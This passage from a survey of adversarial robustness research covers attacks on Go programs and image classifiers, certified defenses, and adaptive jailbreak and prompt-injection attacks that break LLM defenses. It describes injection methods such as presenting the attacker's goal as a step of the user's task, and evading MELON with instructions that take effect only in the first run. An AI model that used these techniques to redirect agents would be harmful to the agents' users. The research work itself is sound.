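Some training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. As the training budget rose past 4/255, the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept rising for a while, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would choose the network trained at 16/255 over the one trained at 4/255, even though the 16/255 network does worse on both ordinary images and unforeseen attacks.

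Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not by itself explain this decline. A network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks had a similar accuracy of 76.8% on those images, but scored 50.7 against the unforeseen attacks. Training on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. Networks trained on a particular attack scored above 80 against it, so the combined training left most of the gap.

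### Euclidean certificates and $\ell_\infty$ attacks

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of robustness in one defense, HyCAS. HyCAS adds random noise to the input and inside the network, and limits how quickly the outputs can change as the input changes. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two noise levels, the paper reports correct, certified answers for 54.8% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 23.4% at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0. Covering every change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74, so these certificates cover between 12.5% and 23.4% of images at that budget.

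Dhar and colleagues also plot certified Euclidean accuracy alongside measured accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and conclude that "as the certified radius widens, empirical robustness inevitably contracts." The plot may not show a conflict between the two, because the attack budget seems to grow along the same axis as the radius. Both accuracies would then fall for any classifier, since both tests get harder. A better test would keep the $\ell_\infty$ budget fixed and compare versions of the network with wider and narrower certificates. The closest comparison in the paper is between the two noise levels. They report that more noise extended both kinds of robustness to larger changes, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.4% to 80.7%.

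The HyCAS results are poor evidence that Euclidean certificates bring strong $\ell_\infty$ robustness, although the measured accuracy is remarkably high. On chest X-rays, HyCAS was 86.9% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 89.5% without an attack and 74.2% for ordinary adversarial training under the same attack. But RobustBench would exclude HyCAS for its randomness, and AutoAttack may have missed many errors. The paper also prints identical HyCAS scores and error margins for two different gradient attacks, while every other defense's scores differ between them, so one set may be a copying error.

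### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. The threat model allows every legal move, with no image to alter and no distance limit. The attack is an adversarial policy, a program trained to exploit the mistakes of one particular opponent. Go looks like a favorable case for robustness because the best programs play far better than people and learn by competing against themselves.

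Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps per move, called "visits". The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights.

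The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker trained against the patched program exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. With KataGo searching at 4,096 visits, where it plays well above the level of the best human players, the new attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched program and 97.3% against the original. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the new attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%. The new attacker otherwise plays Go poorly, and amateurs can beat it.

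KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

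| Defense | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, next attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
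| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the attackers in the table used a version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could avoid the blunders almost every time, so even a 42% loss rate is a serious failure for a program this strong.

The last column includes computation inherited from earlier attackers. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo needed only about 293 additional days on a single graphics processor, or 0.7% of KataGo's total. The transformer's figure is high because the program had only 563 such days of training, while its attacker started from an earlier attacker that had already used 2,223. The shares give an upper bound on the computation a successful attack requires, since a better training method might need less. Tseng and colleagues point out that nobody can search all possible methods for the one that needs the least.

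Later work has not settled whether other designs would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers reduced the ring attack's estimated success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The estimate comes from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had already recorded, so it covers only an old attack. Both Go papers had suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in another two-player game. The resulting programs were generally harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still won more than half its games against each of them.

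Testers also have to tune their attackers for each defense. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defenses for agents that learn from rewards, and 432 attackers with different training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defense overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

### What partial transfer supports

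Training on one attack can protect quite well against others. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks was 53.4% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 0% for an undefended network. Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, which mixes random distortions into the training images but involves no adversarial training, raised a network's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unattacked images. In Go, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, although the program had not trained against this attacker.

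It is therefore reasonable to expect some protection from attacks outside the training set, especially if they resemble the training attacks and the attacker does not adapt. But this sets no upper limit on the risk from an untested attack. Suppose a network is 60% accurate under each of six attacks. Its risk against an attacker who can use all six is at least 40%, and a seventh attack could reduce its accuracy to zero. The nine-round Go program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but lost 59% to the next attacker.

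These failures also do not show that broad robustness is impossible. Tramèr and Boneh proved a conflict for one artificial task, and the Go results cover only three defenses. Go does have a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The rules forbid repeating a position, so every game must end, and every finite game of this kind has such a strategy. Nobody knows how to compute it for a full-sized board.

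## Experiments in which stronger attacks overturn results on language models

Attacks on language models resemble the attacks on Go programs more than those on image classifiers, because the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a chatbot produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, text on a web page might make an email assistant delete its owner's messages. Injections mainly threaten agents, which act through tools such as email programs and web browsers. A model could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request. But a defense against injection also has to let the agent finish the user's task, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive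 Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*.

### Attackers who can write anything

Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image so that the original label stays correct. They have no similar reason to limit a jailbreak prompt, because a developer forbids the model from giving weapon instructions whatever the prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that no meaningful bound on a jailbreak attacker exists. A prompt injection attacker can usually write anything in the one document or tool result they control.

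Attacks are harder to find on language models than on image classifiers, mainly because text can't be changed by small amounts. An attacker can move a pixel value slightly along a gradient, but language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between them. The number of possible inputs is not the main difficulty, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, far fewer than the $17^{3072}$ allowed versions of a small image. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, needs about 256,000 queries to find a 20-token string. Attackers therefore often rely on people or other language models to write their prompts. Because the search is so much less reliable, a failed attack on a language model is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

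The threat model can also be unclear. If a user pastes in a forbidden text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is forbidden but gives the user no new information. Rando and colleagues note that researchers have no common standard for which prompts count as attacks.

### Judging whether a jailbreak worked

Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgment, whereas anyone can check whether a classifier labeled a panda "gibbon". Early studies searched the answers for set phrases. Most now use another language model, called a judge, to decide.

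*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four judges with human ratings. The study ran five attacks on four open models and had people rate 6,642 answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. On a sample with equal numbers of each, the four judges did little better than chance. The four judges would probably do better on unfiltered answers, which would include the clear refusals that the first judge had removed.

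Judging errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who collects 100 answers to each request will seem to succeed on 63% of requests, even if the model never complies. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. Best-of-N had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

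A success rate from an unreliable judge is not a valid lower bound on risk, because $\hat L\le L$ holds only if every counted failure is real. Prompt injections are easier to score because a program can check whether the agent sent the attacker's email.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses' developers had tested them with either a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack run with little computing power.

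The new attacks came from four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's slopes to choose replacement tokens.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding texts that come closer to success.
- Search keeps a pool of attack texts and asks a language model to improve the best ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers write and revise texts themselves. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

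For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Two of the defenses change only how the system presents text to the model. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents handle tasks such as email, messaging and travel. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Human attackers also found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. A common method was to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.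 Repeating the user's request does little against this method, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

MELON, described in its original paper as a "provable defense", runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON blocks it, on the assumption that the call came from the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack search that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. A search that used MELON's design succeeded 95% of the time, because it found instructions that take effect only in the first run.

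The table gives results for two other models on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last four defenses before MELON are filters that flag suspicious text.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
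| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack's 1% success rate against Spotlighting was measured on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions. Without Spotlighting, the attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static success rate only from 30% to 28%. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A low success rate in a static test can therefore be due to the model rather than the defense.

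PIGuard protected Gemini best, but Gemini then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but one such defense, Spotlighting, reduced the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

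In the 29 scenarios tried by both the human attackers and the search, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans because many people worked independently and the search ran only once. Success rates per attempt were far lower. In a travel scenario with GPT-5, the success rate rounds to 0.0%, which means fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded, yet the researchers report that the human attackers beat every challenge.

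Part of the difference between static and adaptive tests comes simply from repeated attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker had ten attempts per request. On one of its two models, most of the increase remained when the attacker never saw the responses. Real attackers can also try again, so this doesn't make the static results more reassuring.

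### Defenses that have done better since

He et al. developed RETA, which trains a model to check at every step whether its next action serves the user's request. They tested it on two small models with six adaptive attacks. Each attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models. With 40 scenarios per attack, these averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. If every success was on a different scenario, an attacker who tried all six attacks would succeed on 17.5% of the scenarios for the first model and 22.5% for the second. The results are promising, but RETA's developers ran the tests themselves, as did the developers of many defenses that later failed.

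OpenAI has applied adversarial training on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker found more successful injections than human competitors had in the same scenarios. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On scenarios held out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

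That rate is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works could be higher. The test also used the same attacker that had supplied the training examples, although that attacker could adapt to the finished model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from an earlier human competition, but people had written those attacks against older models, so the test was static. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

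Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how much a result can depend on the attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker uses prompt injection to try to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a pulse rate while the agent books a tutor. A program counts the attack as successful only if the tool and its inputs match the target almost exactly. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and could make 320 queries in total. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

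| Defended model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A tester who used only the weaker attacker would have found no failures in Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger attacker with more queries broke it in 34% of the same scenarios. Human attacks from a public competition had also made the problem look nearly solved, because they succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models.

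The 34% doesn't measure how often the model would do something harmful. The researchers chose harmless goals so that the model couldn't resist simply by recognizing danger, and they switched off Google's defenses outside the model. But the test was too easy on the models in one respect, because the attackers worked from a fixed list of strategies. When they could add each successful strategy to the list for later scenarios, the share that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted at 150 queries fell from about 35% to 5%.

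*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a narrow task, though, because the developer knows in advance which secrets to look for.

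CaMeL and similar systems plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a step to the plan, but they suit only tasks an agent can plan in advance. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their study because attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether defenses outside the model withstand strong, optimized attacks. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a proven limit on what untrusted text can authorize held against every adaptive attacker, though some attacks still changed the task or the format of the answer.

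### Risk and the attacker's computation

A success rate doesn't show how much work an attack took. A model that gives in at once and a model that gives in on the tenth attempt both count as broken. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot risk against the attacker's computation. For $N$ harmful requests and a limit of $\lambda$ queries per request, they compute

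$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[t_i\le\lambda],\qquad \bar C(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,t_i)}c_t$$

Here $t_i$ is the query on which the attack first succeeds on request $i$, and $c_t$ is the number of arithmetic operations in step $t$. $\hat R$ is the share of requests broken so far, and $\bar C$ is the average computation spent per request. Plotting $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ as $\lambda$ rises gives a risk-compute curve. If one model's curve is lower than another's at every point, the attack needs more computation to reach the same risk against the first model.

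The computation per query varies widely. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations to write 250 tokens. One step of GCG on the same model tests 128 candidate strings and takes about 105 trillion operations.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, using three attacks with up to ten queries per request. GCG uses gradients to alter the prompt, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and JailBroken inserts the request into templates.

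| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Trillions of operations to reach 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | Trillions of operations to reach 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Safety training made the model harder to break with PAIR, which rewrites prompts, but much easier to break with GCG, which follows gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, while GCG produces strings unlike ordinary text. The attack budget also matters. Under PAIR, the safety-trained model, SafeRL, is less robust than the model without this training at small budgets and more robust at larger ones. A developer who tested with only one attack or one budget could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the training.

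If an attacker uses whichever of the three attacks works best on each model, the success rate is 98% on the original and 83% on SafeRL, so the training did help against these attacks. But it raised the least computation needed to reach 50% risk by only 16%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the paper's own formula, applied to typical text lengths, gives about 29 trillion operations for a single call to the judge, more than the 21.2 trillion listed for the entire template attack. The success rates don't depend on these estimates of computation, but they do depend on an automated judge, and none of the three attacks adapted to a particular defense.

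### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defenses has become harder in three ways since it turned to language models. Problems are harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning and attackers have no clear limits. They are harder to solve, because the search for the worst input is unreliable and there is little basis for certificates like those for image classifiers. Results are harder to evaluate, because judges make mistakes and companies change their models without notice. After a decade, researchers have not solved even the problem of small changes to images. Rando and colleagues therefore want researchers seeking scientific understanding to work on narrower problems that they can state formally.

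Some researchers reply that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues answer that users can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack but see barely any improvement in the worst case.

Ehghaghi and colleagues think that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. Security engineers often ask how much work a break-in requires, and a defender can succeed by making attacks cost more than they bring in. If a fraud brings in $50 and the necessary jailbreak costs $100, the fraudster has no reason to attempt it. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard and don't count a defense as secure merely because breaking it takes a cluster of processors a day.

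Making attacks require more effort is a sensible aim, but it is hard to show that they require a lot. As with the Go programs, the easiest known attack sets only an upper limit on the effort needed. Defenses can also make one method harder and leave another easy. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the computation GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Attackers can also reuse their work. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized on the smallest model succeeded on 15% of requests to the much larger Qwen3-8B.

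The results of Kurakin and colleagues are evidence against the claim that the field is making no progress. With the same attacker, the same budget and no judge, the share of scenarios resisted rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon. But the drop from 100% to 66% under a better attacker with more queries supports the narrower claim about the worst case. Whether making attacks harder is enough depends on the harm. A fraudster may give up or choose another target, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs to succeed only once and may be willing to put in far more effort.

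## What certificates prove, and for which inputs

Proving an upper bound on adversarial risk requires showing that, for a good share of inputs, no allowed change leads to an error. For image classifiers, researchers either calculate limits on what the network can output near an image, or have it classify many noisy copies of the image, take the most common label, and prove that a small change to the image can't alter that label. Some have since adapted the second method to language models.

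### Interval bounds

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the answer is right when the margin is above zero. To certify an image, a program called a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero for every change to the image that the threat model allows.

Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and the attacker can set each of them anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Its margin is

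$$m=\text{ReLU}(x+y)-\text{ReLU}(x-y)-0.7$$

1. The sum $x+y$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A ReLU passes positive values on, so the first term has the same range.
2. The difference $x-y$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The margin is therefore at least $0.8-0.2-0.7=-0.1$.

Since −0.1 is below zero, the verifier can't issue a certificate. But the network is robust here, because the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. The sum is 0.8 only if both inputs are 0.4, and then the difference is 0, so the second term can't be 0.2 at the same time. Interval arithmetic gives too low a bound because it bounds the two terms as if they varied independently, and the error tends to grow with every layer. In exact arithmetic, an interval bound never certifies a fragile input, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

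### Tighter verifiers and certified training

A more careful verifier keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. For a difference between −0.2 and 0.2, the second ReLU is never higher than the straight line $0.5(x-y)+0.1$. Putting this line in place of the ReLU gives

$$m\ge 0.5x+1.5y-0.8$$

The right side reaches its minimum, 0, when both inputs are 0.4. This is better than −0.1, but the margin has to be above zero. No other line would help, because this one already touches the ReLU at both ends of its range. Any method that replaces each unit separately with the tightest convex shape around it, using only the range of that unit's input, cannot prove a bound above 0 in this example. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

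A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. If $x\ge y$, the margin is $2y-0.7$. If $x<y$, it is $x+y-0.7$. Both are at least 0.1, so the verifier can now certify the input. Each additional unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases, and this doubling is how the worst-case hardness of verification appears in practice.

Developers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe how this differs from adversarial training. Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst loss in the neighborhood, while certified training reduces an upper bound, usually from intervals. The best recent methods for ReLU networks minimize a mixture:

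$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{(loss on adversarial examples)}+\alpha\cdot\text{(loss from interval bounds)}$$

In AD-CERT, the first part of the mixture comes from a "teacher", a network that has already had adversarial training. The new network, or student, learns to give the same class probabilities on adversarial examples as the teacher gives on the unaltered images. The mixture isn't a bound on the risk, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier checks the network after training. Oddly, training with loose interval bounds works better than training with tighter ones. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly during training, which makes it harder to minimize.

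### Certified and attacked accuracy side by side

Melis and colleagues tested each student and its teacher with AutoAttack and with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images and 200 classes.

| Images and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
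|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | None of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | None of 10 images |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

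The student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so its adversarial risk on these images is about 64%, known to within one percentage point. The teacher may well be more robust, since it kept 41.99% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues list the teacher's certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that, because they would be unsurprising even if the verifier could certify a fifth of all images. At this budget, RobustBench's top network has an accuracy under attack more than twice the student's certified accuracy, but there is no proof for that figure either.

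Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack sometimes shows with certainty which is more robust. SortNet, a network whose design limits how quickly its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This exceeds the student's accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust on these images, even if better attacks are found.

More often the ranges overlap. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an accuracy under attack of 68.38%. CC-DIST, a rival method, had 59.80% and 69.97%. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is over five points higher, but CC-DIST's true robust accuracy could still be higher than AD-CERT's. A higher certified accuracy can mean that a network is more robust or only that it is easier to verify.

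### Variation between training seeds

AD-CERT's lead over the best earlier ReLU networks averages only 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give a reason to distrust leads this small. They trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed used in training. Accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for up to five minutes each. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

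Networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars varied less, with a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. Even this is larger than the biggest gain in any of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed. Those gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

The comparison is not quite fair to the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the papers mostly concern training or designs meant to make certification easier. Le and Cao also chose budgets at which the certified share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks matter most. AD-CERT's MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 98.53% at a budget of 0.1, more than ten times larger than theirs, and such networks may not vary as much. But Le and Cao are right to ask for confidence intervals, because a single training run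 cannot show that a gain of 0.37 points comes from the method.

Seed variance doesn't weaken any individual certificate, because each certificate is a proof about one finished network. A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates, but whether its advantage would carry over to new images depends on the data. When Le and Cao split their images into halves, the correlation between the seeds' results on the two halves was at least 96.6% for MNIST but as low as 31.1% for Mars.

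### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to follow the calculation inside a network, so they only work on fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, runs the network on the copies, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this method in 2019.

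Suppose the network gives the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $d$, some noisy copies become more likely and others less. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat the worst case as a packing problem. The worst possible network is right on exactly those copies that the attacker's move makes rarest, until they add up to $p$. With normal noise, these copies fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After the move, the share of right answers is therefore at least

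$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right answer keeps its majority as long as this exceeds 1/2, which is the case for every distance below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.32. An attacker who moves the image by 0.2 cannot lower the share of right answers from 90% to below 68.5%. Some network with the same $p$ would fall to exactly 68.5%, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

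The true value of $p$ is unknown, so the system estimates it from a sample of copies. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993. At $\sigma=0.25$, the radius then cannot exceed about 0.80. A million copies with the same label would raise this limit to about 1.09, so a hundred times as much computation adds just over a third to the radius. Each such certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid.

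Adding more noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but the network then has to recognize noisier images. The noise is already far larger than the changes the certificate covers. At $\sigma=0.25$, it moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 14, over 40 times the radius of 0.32. The same noise moves a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about 97.

If the vote is too close, the system abstains. Certified accuracy counts abstentions on test images as failures, but the system can also abstain on altered images inside a certified radius. An attacker who moves an image almost to the edge of the radius may leave the right answer with barely more than half the vote. The proof covers only an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, which that answer would still win. A real system counting a few hundred copies might often abstain, which is a failure if the user needs a decision.

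### Smoothing on ImageNet and its cost

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, GenEllips, with published results on ImageNet. The two leading methods clean the noisy copies before classifying them, using diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise.

| Method | Certified accuracy at Euclidean distance 1.0 | Certified accuracy at 2.0 | Minutes per image |
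|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (diffusion) | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Denoising with a ready-made diffusion model | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 45.0% | 28.0% | 3.0 (for ordinary smoothing) |
| GenEllips | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |

At DensePure's speed, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take about three and a half years on the same hardware.

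These figures can't be compared directly with the best results under attack. Swin-L's robust accuracy of 62.3%, for example, was measured against changes of up to 4/255 to every value. A certificate covering all such changes would need a Euclidean radius of 6.1, three times the largest in the table. None of these certificates apply at the budgets researchers usually use to test ImageNet networks against attacks.

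GenEllips does not provide certificates in the full sense, because its bound depends on an unproven estimate. It uses a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, fits an ellipsoid to the features of each class, and chooses the class whose ellipsoid fits best. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove how far the features can move before the label changes. Converting this into a distance between images, the certified radius, requires an upper limit on how fast the features change as the image changes. They estimate this limit with a method called CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and extrapolates to the largest. A sample can easily miss the steepest slope, and if the true maximum is twice the estimate, the true radius is half the reported one. On CIFAR-10, the reported certified accuracy at distance 0.5 is 78.2%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in their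 comparison. Until someone proves a limit on the slopes, the 78.2% is an estimate and does not bound the risk.

### Rounding errors and wrong labels

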